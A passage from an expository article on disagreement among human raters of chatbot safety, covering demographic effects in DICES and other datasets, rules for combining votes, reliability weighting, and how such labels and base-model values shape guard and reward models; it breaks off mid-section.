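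Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations a few wide splits will turn up by chance. To look for regular patterns they fitted Bayesian multilevel models to about 101,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations. In simplified form:

rating = α + aᵢ + cⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

Here aᵢ is the general strictness of rater i, and cⱼ is how unsafe raters generally find conversation j. The X terms are traits such as race, gender, age and education, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Without aᵢ and cⱼ, the model would treat hundreds of ratings from one very strict person as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. The researchers also fitted versions that allowed the effect of race to depend on the other traits.

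Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were about 53% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% on conversations that experts considered benign to 53% on extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters.

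Only ten raters were Indigenous, however. In one estimate, Indigenous raters with a high school education or less were about three times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71 times, so the data fit anything from a slight decrease to a very large increase. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction, reporting more unsafe ratings from older raters in one passage and from younger raters in another. The models with combined traits predicted ratings about as well as those without them.

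Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, asked whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. They measured this with a group association index:

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of 1 means group membership makes no difference to agreement. A value above 1 suggests that members share a view. A value below 1 means they agree more with outsiders than with each other.

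The researchers used permutation tests to check whether a value could be due to chance. They repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the 104 raters, left the ratings unchanged, and recalculated the measures. If the real value is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation.

No age group or gender stood out. White men had the highest index, 1.262, and were the only group whose index stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests. They rated conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. Among the groups with a significant result before that correction, Asian women had the lowest index, 0.540, so this pool had no shared "Asian women's view" of these conversations.

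Each of these two groups had nine members. The White men's index is also a ratio of two small numbers, 0.218 for agreement within the group and 0.173 for agreement with everyone else, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues advise developers to prioritize diversity of race and gender over diversity of age. This seems a reasonable guide to which differences to look for, but it would be a mistake to hire one White man and treat his labels as representative of White men.

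Some differences between groups may not be about safety. If one group more often misread the task and judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, the misreading would appear in these analyses as a difference in perspective.

### Individuals, countries and moral values

Movva and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, rate the 350 conversations. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of the 112 raters who had chosen "unsafe", compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. GPT-4 reached 0.59 when the prompt required it to analyse the conversation before rating it, but only 0.47 when it gave just a rating.

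Replacing a typical rater with GPT-4 would bring in a policy that is more lenient than most people's about advice on sensitive matters and stricter about prejudice. GPT-4 passed 27 conversations that most people called unsafe. In 17 of those, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a sensitive matter, such as recommending "open and honest communication" to a user who was cheating on his wife. GPT-4 also flagged 21 conversations that most people called safe, and 15 of those involved stereotypes or a neutral answer to a hateful remark.

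The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others. They found no significant differences among ten groups defined by race and gender, but they had too little data to rule differences out. A random set of raters as large as the group of Latina women, for example, could have produced any correlation with GPT-4 between 0.44 and 0.64.

Variation among individual raters was easier to see. Their correlations with GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all 112 raters. Within single groups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 to 0.132, so knowing a rater's race and gender often didn't narrow the spread at all.

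Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had 4,309 participants in 21 countries rate social media comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Average ratings differed significantly between most of the world regions they compared, and were highest in Arab countries and Latin America. Yet region accounted for only 0.7% of the variation and country for 2.9%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%. Participants had to report a high level of English, which may have hidden some of the difference between countries. Some of the variation between individuals may reflect how they use the scale, since two people who find a comment equally offensive can give it different scores.

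Participants also completed a questionnaire on moral values. Those who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm, a value called Care, found more comments offensive. Each extra point of Care, on a scale from 1 to 5, went with an offensiveness rating only 0.14 points higher. Participants more concerned with Purity, meaning the avoidance of bodily and spiritual contamination, also found more comments offensive, but this effect was weaker. Moral values help explain differences in the ratings, but most of the variation between individuals remains unexplained.

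The researchers then compared the ratings with those of Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores text for toxicity. Its scores correlated best with the majority ratings from Latin America and Arab countries, and worst with those from Oceania and the region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The researchers suggest that the industry's reliance on crowdworkers from the Global South could be one reason. If so, North American websites may be moderating comments by a standard their own users don't share.

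Group membership can have a large effect on labels yet explain little of their overall variation. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators. This implies that if a White annotator would flag a tweet 10% of the time, a Black annotator would flag it about 38% of the time. Yet differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation, because most tweets were clear to everyone. Such shares depend on which items researchers choose, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues deliberately filled half their set with comments likely to divide people. Raters should account for more of the variation when a developer labels mostly borderline cases.

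### Predicting who will disagree

Few projects can afford a hundred ratings per item, so researchers have tried to predict the missing ones. In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) built DiADEM, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each demographic trait when predicting who will disagree. This is more cautious than deciding beforehand that, say, race matters and age doesn't. They also found that ordinary language models failed to recover the structure of human disagreement, even when told to reason step by step.

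Demographic information seems to help most when the text is ambiguous. The model in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) adjusts its predictions more on items that people disagree about. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, predict disagreement both between and within groups using only each rater's group, so raters don't have to share more personal details. In small groups, though, a rare combination of traits can identify individual raters. DICES has four multiracial women after exclusions, and a model that predicts their ratings well may have learned only about those four people. Testing it on new raters would help show whether its predictions generalize.

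Some "demographic" ratings come from language models instead of people. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) presents Demo-SafetyBench, a set of 43,050 prompts with demographic profiles. That number equals 350 DICES conversations times 123 raters. The profiles also come from DICES, where they describe the people who rated the conversations, not the users who wrote them. Gemma, GPT-4o and Llama 2 received each prompt with a profile and judged its safety, and no human rated anything for the benchmark.

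The models gave higher risk scores to prompts with White profiles than to those with Asian profiles, and slightly higher scores for men than for women. In DICES, White male raters leaned towards "safe". The tasks differ, since the models judged users' prompts and the people judged chatbot replies, but these results don't suggest that the models reproduced the views of the groups named in the profiles. Naseem and colleagues also treat GPT-4o's low sensitivity to the profiles as a strength. If the aim is to represent different groups, low sensitivity could equally mean that the model ignored them.

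Other attempts to have models play demographic roles have had mixed results. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), profiles improved a model's agreement with human raters of images only slightly and inconsistently. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) gives an example of a model correctly predicting that a Canadian would object to a post attacking Canadians, but the same method also led to the assumption that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence. A developer who fills a gap in the rater pool this way may be adding a stereotype of the missing people.

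### Whom to ask

A representative sample suits a developer who wants to know what the public, or its own users, would accept. It gives the developer a defensible answer to the charge that a few employees imposed their taste. But the developer has to decide which public to sample, and a sample of 100 may include only one or two members of a small minority, whom the others will outvote. A representative sample also doesn't ensure that raters can recognise a dangerous chemical.

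For insults and threats, there is a strong case for asking the people they target. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that the crucial question about hate speech is whether it offends the group it targets, which may be a small part of the rater pool. Members of that group may recognise a reference that others miss, and they bear the harm if the grader lets it through. But they differ so much that it is hard to decide who speaks for the group. Volunteers may also be unusual. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) recruited 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers with an interest in the subject for a dataset about the public shaming of celebrities, and accepted that this left the pool demographically unbalanced. Many harms also have no obvious group to ask, such as advice on burglary, which could affect nearly everyone.

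The developer's staff know the written policy best and can correct it when a case exposes a gap, so they are a natural source of gold labels for prescriptive annotation. But they are also likely to share assumptions that none of them notices, and the 34% disagreement in DICES suggests how far their judgment can differ from a crowd's. A company that uses staff labels should describe the result as its own policy, not as human judgment in general.

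Some harms should be rated by experts. Judging whether a set of instructions would let someone make a nerve agent, for example, requires knowledge of chemistry. If 80% of the public rated working instructions harmless, that would be a reason to leave the decision to chemists. Replies about drug doses and computer security flaws also need expert raters, because how alarming a reply looks can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

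Experts don't always agree, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study showed, and their knowledge covers only part of the decision. In one DICES conversation, a user asks what to do about a cough, the chatbot recommends tea, and 63% of the raters in Movva and colleagues' analysis call the reply unsafe. A doctor can judge whether tea is likely to hurt anyone. But the raters may have objected to a chatbot answering health questions at all, and a doctor has no special authority on whether it should.

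A developer could ask doctors to estimate the harm, ask users how much risk they accept in return for an answer, and have staff write the decision into the guideline. The lynching tree case doesn't call for more specialist knowledge, but a developer that can afford only a few raters for such replies should make sure that some of them are Black.

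## Settling disagreements between raters

Suppose a developer makes sure that two of the five raters who judge the lynching tree conversation are Black. Those two call the reply unsafe, and the other three call it safe. Under a majority vote the label is "safe", as it would have been without them. The adjudication rule determines how much each rater's view counts, so choosing it is a policy decision, even though it looks like data cleaning.

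### Rules for combining votes

Majority vote gives an item the label that most of its raters chose. It favours the largest group in the rater pool, and a smaller group can lose nearly every contested vote without anyone noticing.

A stricter rule marks an item unsafe if anyone objects. This lets the most cautious rater decide each item, and that rater may also be the most careless. Adding raters also makes the policy stricter. If 5% of people would object to a reply, a panel of three flags it 14% of the time and a panel of ten 40% of the time.

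A unanimity filter keeps only the items on which all raters agree. The remaining labels are clean, but they mostly cover easy cases. The grader will still have to score borderline replies after release, and nobody will have decided how it should score them.

Under expert override, an expert's gold label replaces the crowd's label. This favours the developer's reading of the policy and would change about a third of the labels in DICES.

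A developer can also keep the full distribution of ratings, recording that 45% of raters chose "unsafe" instead of reducing the votes to a single label. This preserves the minority's judgments, but somebody still has to choose a cutoff before the grader can block anything.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose 70% of raters belong to group A, whose members call a certain item unsafe 30% of the time, and 30% belong to group B, whose members call it unsafe 80% of the time. A rater drawn at random says "unsafe" with probability p = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45. If three raters vote independently, the chance that at least two say "unsafe" is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 43%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)³, or about 83%.

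| Three raters drawn from | Majority says unsafe | At least one objects | Unanimity filter discards the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 43% | 83% | 74% |
| Group A only | 22% | 66% | 63% |
| Group B only | 90% | 99% | 48% |

Majority vote can label the item unsafe 22% or 90% of the time, depending on which annotators were working that day. The unanimity filter discards about three quarters of such items from the mixed pool. Although 45% of votes were "unsafe", only about 35% of the items it keeps have that label.

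The 43% is a problem in itself, because majority vote will label about 430 of every thousand items like this one unsafe and the rest safe, although the items don't differ in any way that matters. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes the same effect with two sentences that contain the same phrase. One panel finds the phrase offensive and another doesn't, so the sentences get opposite labels and the model has to learn from a contradiction, even though each rater may have been consistent.

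More raters would reduce this noise, but the majority would also side with group A more often. With 25 raters from the mixed pool, the majority says "unsafe" about 30% of the time. With all 100, it does so about 11% of the time, so group B's view hardly ever reaches the grader.

### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Some developers don't want to count a careless rater's vote as much as a careful one's. The classic method for this comes from Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 proposed estimating each rater's error rates and the true labels together. For a safe-or-unsafe label, the model gives each rater j two numbers. One is sⱼ, the chance that the rater flags an item that really is unsafe. The other is fⱼ, the chance of a false alarm on an item that really is safe. If π is the share of unsafe items in the dataset, the odds that an item is unsafe are:

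odds = π / (1 − π) × ∏ (sⱼ / fⱼ) × ∏ ((1 − sⱼ) / (1 − fⱼ))

The first product runs over the raters who said "unsafe" and the second over those who said "safe". Since nobody knows the true labels, the algorithm usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. It estimates each rater's s and f from those labels, uses them to recompute the odds for each item, re-estimates s and f from those odds, and repeats until the values stabilize.

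This works well against raters who click at random. Their s and f are equal, so both ratios become 1 and their votes have no effect. But the same arithmetic can discount a minority whose members disagree for a reason.

Suppose 10% of items are unsafe and every rater catches 90% of them. Group A's estimated false-alarm rate is 5% and group B's is 20%. Two raters from B call an item unsafe and one from A calls it safe. The odds that the item is unsafe are 1/9 × (0.9/0.2)² × (0.1/0.95), or about 0.24, which is a 19% chance. The algorithm therefore labels it safe, although two of the three raters called it unsafe. If group B's estimated false-alarm rate had also been 5%, the chance would have been 79%.

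Group B could have got its bad record by being outvoted. In the first round, each objection that the majority didn't share counted as a false alarm, and the model then gave B's labels less weight, even on items where B had the majority. With some data, a large, consistent minority can sometimes pull the estimates toward its own view. But the model assumes that each item has one true label and that raters make mistakes independently, and neither assumption holds when a group of raters shares a view about slurs.

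### How BeaverTails and Aegis settled conflicts

Published datasets use mixtures of these rules, and finding out which can take some work. BeaverTails, from Peking University, is a dataset of questions and chatbot answers. In *BEAVERTAILS*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report an average of 3.34 labels for each of 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs in the larger version, with 81.68% agreement on whether a pair was safe. They don't say how to merge conflicting labels, so anyone who trains a grader on the data has to pick a rule or give the grader contradictory copies of the same item.

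The researchers' own experiments avoided the problem because they used a smaller version of the dataset, in which one rater judged each pair. Their moderation model therefore learned from single opinions, with no second rating to show which ones were contested.

The research team settled much of the disagreement before labels entered the dataset. Applicants had to match the team's answers on at least 90% of a test, and the team hired about 70 of roughly 200. It then sampled at least 10% of each batch of labels and required 90% agreement with its own judgment. It rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Raters and researchers disagreed, for instance, about how far a factual mistake makes an answer harmful and how a chatbot should handle gun control or the legalisation of marijuana.

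Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues attribute much of the rise to a new procedure, in which raters checked each pair of answers against 14 categories of harm before ranking them. This may well have cleared up real confusion, but it was always the raters who moved towards the researchers, so this was expert override applied to the raters instead of their labels. The researchers didn't ask for 100% agreement, partly because they thought it might introduce more of their own biases.

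A team of 12 raters labeled Nvidia's Aegis dataset, and each item received at least three labels. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) reports about 74% agreement and says that project leads rechecked at least 15% of the work. Its description of the annotation explains how leads corrected raters, but not how the team chose a final label when raters disagreed.

Raters for Nvidia's dataset could label an item "Needs Caution" if they were unsure or lacked context, and about 13% of the labelled items fell into this category. The researchers trained one version of Llama Guard with these items counted as unsafe, which they called defensive, and another with them counted as safe, which they called permissive. They compared the versions by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe items a grader catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The permissive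 version scored higher on a test set from OpenAI, at 0.77 against 0.68, and the defensive version scored higher on Nvidia's own test set, at 0.85 against 0.76.

But the two versions scored almost the same on both test sets on a measure that ignores where the cutoff lies. They ranked items about equally well and differed mainly in their cutoffs, so which one looked better depended on whose cutoff the test set used.

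*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which describes the second version of the dataset, does state its rules. Raters labelled whole conversations, and their majority vote decided the label for the user's prompt. If that label was "safe", the chatbot's response got the same label. If it was "unsafe", the prompt alone might have been at fault, so three language models voted on the response.

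The researchers chose those three models and their prompts by how well the resulting labels matched those of WildGuard, another guard model, whose licence kept Nvidia from using it directly. WildGuard's standard for a safe response therefore influenced the labels, though a reader could easily miss this. Training on the language models' votes gave much better results in classifying responses than training on the conversation labels. Part of that gain may be circular, since one of the three test sets was WildGuard's own.

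"Needs Caution" counted as safe in all the reported experiments, so an item that one rater calls unsafe and two rate "Needs Caution" is labeled safe, even though no rater chose that label. The paper does not specify how to settle some cases, including an even split among four raters and a three-way split between "safe", "unsafe" and "Needs Caution".

### Reasons that votes don't record

All these rules take votes as input, but raters can cast the same vote for quite different reasons. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images for harm and invited them to explain their ratings. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts written to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Participants left 5,372 comments on 1,000 prompt-image pairs.

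The form asked whether an image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, but many comments were about something else. Some people rated the prompt, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes". Others treated the generator's technical failures as harm, and one took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain". Participants mentioned fear 233 times, more than any other emotion, and many of these mentions concerned images they hadn't rated as harmful.

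An adjudicator who reads such comments can consider the raters' reasons as well as their votes. If a rater marked an image unsafe because of the prompt, the adjudicator can discard the label as a misreading of the task. A complaint about a mangled face may belong in a separate category for image quality. If a rater noticed a stereotype that the others missed, that one comment may be a good reason to overrule four votes. Wang and colleagues describe a similar earlier protocol, in which raters justified their labels in writing and designated arbitrators reviewed the disagreements before setting the final label.

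The study also asked separately about two things that safety forms usually combine: how harmful the rater found an image, and how harmful other people would find it. The groups' average scores were closer on the second question. On a scale from 0 to 4, men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, while women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. White participants averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black participants averaged 1.09 and 1.23. If a form only asks whether an image is "harmful", some of the disagreement may come from raters answering different questions.

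However, comments can't replace labels. Participants commented on only 16.8% of the items they rated, and a third never commented. An adjudicator who relied on comments would mostly see the views of people who like explaining their ratings.

### Models that keep the disagreement

A developer can train a model to predict how different raters would vote instead of settling each conflict before training. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did this with the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. Their model had a shared part that processed the text and a separate output for each rater. It learned from whatever labels each rater had given, and the researchers then took a majority vote of the 18 predictions.

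This model reached an F1 score of 59.49 out of 100 at predicting the human majority, compared with 57.32 for a model trained on majority labels in the usual way. It took about 22 minutes to train, compared with 20 for the majority-label model. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes and gave a lower score, 53.54, because some raters had labelled too few posts.

F1 rose only slightly, but the balance between missed posts and false alarms changed more. The usual model caught 69% of the hateful posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were hateful. The new model caught 60%, and 59% of the posts it flagged were hateful. A platform that mainly worries about missing hate speech might prefer the usual model, despite its lower F1.

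On a second dataset, with six emotions and 82 raters, the new method beat the old one on only two emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four, but the score ranges still largely overlapped. The method needs many labels from each rater. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces that need by grouping raters who tend to agree and modelling each group, and reports better results than either majority labels or one model per rater.

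The spread of the predictions may be the more useful output. On the hate speech data, it tracked the real disagreement among raters more closely than standard measures of a model's confidence did. It was also wider when the model was wrong, with an average variance of 0.170, compared with 0.049 when the model was right. A developer could send posts with a wide spread to human reviewers.

Taking a majority of the predicted votes still lets the largest group decide the outcome. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose who votes. The study used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 people. Its model combines the text with what it has learned about each rater and the rater's groups, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like. The developer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six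 women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median jury's result.

The jury model's predictions missed individual raters' scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same score for every rater. For Black raters, the jury model's error was 0.65 and the standard model's was 1.12. A version of the jury model given only each rater's groups had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling raters individually.

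Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors found in the original data, where 74% of the labels came from White raters. The new juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. This shows that a jury's composition affects its verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better, and there is no neutral standard to check them against. A developer could also choose jurors to get a particular result, but that choice would be visible in the jury's specification, and the system can search for the smallest change of jurors that would reverse a verdict.

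Reward models raise the same problem with comparisons. If 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, a single reward model has to score one of them higher. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a weight, with the aim that models holding 70% of the weight prefer A. In symbols:

p̂ = Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B)]

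Here αⱼ is the weight of model j, and the bracket is 1 if that model scores A higher and 0 otherwise. If p* is the true share of people who prefer A, the set of models is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of (p̂ − p*)² over all comparisons is at most ε. The researchers prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of raters. They also prove that a developer can remove models whose scores reflect extreme views while losing only a limited amount of accuracy.

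Finding a perfect set of models is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), so the method builds an approximate set one model at a time. The first model learns from the vote shares, and each later one learns from the errors that remain. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares more closely than any single model could by picking one reply in each pair. This comparison is somewhat weak, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can express a 70% preference through the difference between its scores. One of the datasets also used scores from models in place of human votes.

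The method doesn't require a record of who cast which vote, so it protects privacy and saves the developer from defining groups. But many mixtures of opinion produce the same vote shares, so the models in the set don't correspond to real communities.

It also suits matters of taste better than dangerous requests. One way to use the set is to train a chatbot on each reward model and, for every request, pick one at random in proportion to its weight. If chatbots with 20% of the weight would explain how to get past an alarm, a burglar who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting the explanation. Halpern and colleagues themselves say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues.

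### Mistakes and final decisions

An engineer who has to ship a filter may find it excessive to preserve disagreement between raters. Some disagreement is error, because people press the wrong button, skip the instructions or get tired, and preserving their mistakes doesn't make a model more democratic. The filter also has to either block a reply or let it through, even when raters disagree.

Developers don't have to settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. They can look for errors by showing raters some items twice. If a rater's label changes from one week to the next, the change is probably noise. A label that stays the same may reflect a real opinion or a lasting misunderstanding, and a written reason helps to tell which. Experts can settle disputes about facts.

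For the disagreements that remain, the filter needs a cutoff. Suppose a developer treats the share of raters who object as the chance that a reply is unsafe. Blocking then does less expected harm than allowing whenever that share is above

t = cost of blocking a safe reply / (cost of blocking a safe reply + cost of allowing an unsafe one)

If allowing an unsafe reply is four times as bad as blocking a safe one, the cutoff t is 1/5, and the filter should block the item from the worked example, since 45% of raters object to it. If blocking a safe reply is twice as bad as allowing an unsafe one, t is 2/3 and the filter should allow the item. A majority vote sets t at 1/2, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. Few developers would say they are equally bad for advice on self-harm or explosives.

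Besides choosing a cutoff, the developer has to decide how much each group's objections count toward the share. In the example, group B has less weight only because it has fewer members in the pool. If the item is an insult aimed at group B, the developer might give the two groups equal weight. The share of objections would then rise from 45% to 55%, and the filter would block the item even with a cutoff of one half.

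## Training the grader on the labels

Once a developer has one label per item, an engineer trains a model to reproduce the labels. The engineer starts with a base model, whose weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) already reflect a vast amount of text, and chooses a loss, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from the label. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. What the raters knew affects the grader only if it enters the loss.

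### The loss functions

For a guard model, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the label is "unsafe" and 0 if it is "safe", and p is the probability the grader assigns to "unsafe". For an item labelled "unsafe", the loss is 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 2.30 when p = 0.1. The correction is proportional to the gap between y and p, so it is nine times as large when p = 0.1. Labels that contradict the grader's current output therefore change the grader most, and these include both careless mistakes and rare but considered objections.

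The resulting p is easy to misread because it depends on how the engineer turns votes into labels. Suppose the data contain many items like the one in the worked example, to which 45% of raters object. If the engineer trains on every individual vote, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.45. If the engineer trains on majority votes, the loss is lowest when p equals the chance that a majority of the panel votes "unsafe", which is about 0.43 with three raters and below 0.15 with 100. A filter with a cutoff of 1/5 would block the item at the first two values of p but not the third, although the raters' opinions are the same in all three cases.

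For a reward model, the loss comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters chose reply A over reply B:

L = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

The loss is 0.13 when A's score is 2 points higher and 2.13 when it is 2 points lower. If 70% of raters prefer A and the engineer keeps each rater's vote, the loss is lowest when A leads by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. If the engineer keeps only the majority's choice, a bigger lead always lowers the loss, so training on that pair keeps pushing A further ahead.

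Comparisons also discard the size of the difference between two ratings. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often convert ratings into comparisons, which gives a pair rated 1 and 5 the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

The bigger loss is the raters' reasons. Suppose one rater marks the reply with self-harm statistics unsafe because it ranks methods, another marks it unsafe because it has no helpline number, and a third marks it safe. After a majority vote, the guard model's training example contains only the conversation and the word "unsafe". A category code, as in Llama Guard, would add that the problem is self-harm, but not what the chatbot should have done differently. The example also leaves out who objected and the two-to-one split. An engineer can restore the split by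 setting y to 2/3, since cross-entropy works just as well with fractions. Restoring the reasons or the raters' identities would require a different kind of model.

### Cases nobody labelled

The grader also has to score cases that neither the guideline nor the raters considered. The clause on break-ins covers instructions for getting past "a lock, alarm or guard". Suppose a user asks how to talk their way past an office receptionist, and the chatbot supplies a script. A rater who wasn't sure whether a receptionist counts as a guard could mark the reply "unclear" and write down what is missing. An ordinary guard model or reward model can only output a number.

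That number depends on what the script resembles. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, which describes a software library for examining reward models, writes the score as

r = w · h + b

where h is a long list of numbers that the network computes from the text, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. Two texts with a similar h get similar scores. If h places the receptionist script close to advice on distracting a guard, the script will probably score as unsafe. If h places it closer to sales technique, it will probably pass. The base model's earlier training has already shaped h before the engineer uses a single safety label, and many different rules can fit the labels equally well.

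Engineers also influence this extrapolation when they choose the examples. Google's guard model ShieldGemma learned mostly from synthetic text. According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), the team assembled about 134,000 examples and used an older model, Gemma 1, to estimate the chance that each broke a policy. It then selected 15,000 for three raters to label, favouring those with an estimate near 50% and keeping only a small share of those on which Gemma 1 was confident. This uses raters' time efficiently, but it gave them few chances to correct Gemma 1 where it was confident and wrong.

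The ShieldGemma team also extended the labels by rule. A language model replaced words for gender, ethnicity, religion and similar traits with others from the same category, and each new example kept the old label unless a human audit removed it. This teaches the grader that the group named in a sentence shouldn't change the verdict. This policy is reasonable for most sentences, but bad for an insult that depends on a particular group's history.

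### Values that come with the base model

If the base model shapes how a grader extrapolates, two graders trained on the same labels could end up with different policies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested a version of this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They used ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma, to score many possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how highly each model ranked words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values.

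One dictionary separates agency (individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "freedom") from communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed across 27 prompts about the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between averages divided by the typical spread) were 0.40 to 0.43, which is conventionally small to medium. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

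The results from the other dictionary, which covers moral values, were less consistent. For positive prompts, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But only the difference on care clearly reversed for negative prompts. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect which words a model tends to score highly in any answer.

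The researchers then looked for the same split in the base models. They found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only learned to predict text. They also compared every available size of the two families (except the largest Llama) with a score that treats the difference between two models as if it were a reward:

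score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama models give to a word. The first factor keeps words that neither model would produce from dominating the result. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The ten reward models may also differ because their developers trained them differently. To control for this, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the Bradley–Terry loss and the same settings and preference data for both. They used one dataset of about 77,000 preference comparisons and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from another.

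With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama model raised its scores for words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the rest of the data did not close the gap. Across the separate runs, the gap depended much more on the amount of data than on its source. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma.

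Even that figure doesn't hold for every base model. In an exploratory extension, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. The gap between it and the others didn't narrow during training on the 77,000 comparisons, and may have widened. It still hadn't closed in the largest run, which used 106,000. The researchers also plotted Llama-based and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a striking gap between them. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text and could also preserve its values, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of data alone.

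Christian and colleagues' training method may also matter. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might remove more of the difference, but they didn't test this.

The main limitation for a safety grader is that single words are a narrow test of values, and none of these experiments measured a safety verdict. A reward model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" may still give a bomb recipe a very low score. The researchers cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers, but those weren't safety decisions either. If base models do affect verdicts, the effect is most likely to appear in requests where respecting a user's freedom conflicts with caring for them, such as a question about fasting for two weeks. The study doesn't show whether a Llama-based grader would be more permissive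 on such requests.

The guard models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were each trained on about 10,500 examples, fewer than in the smallest of Christian and colleagues' runs. Guard models use a different loss and more specific labels, so the figure of 100,000 doesn't carry over, but developers shouldn't assume that 10,000 labels remove the base model's influence. They could check fairly easily by training two base models on the same labels and reading the items on which their verdicts differ.

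### What a reward model learns from its labels

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured what one set of labels added to a reward model. They used 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained only on other datasets, for tasks such as summarising, and the other on those datasets plus Anthropic's comparisons.

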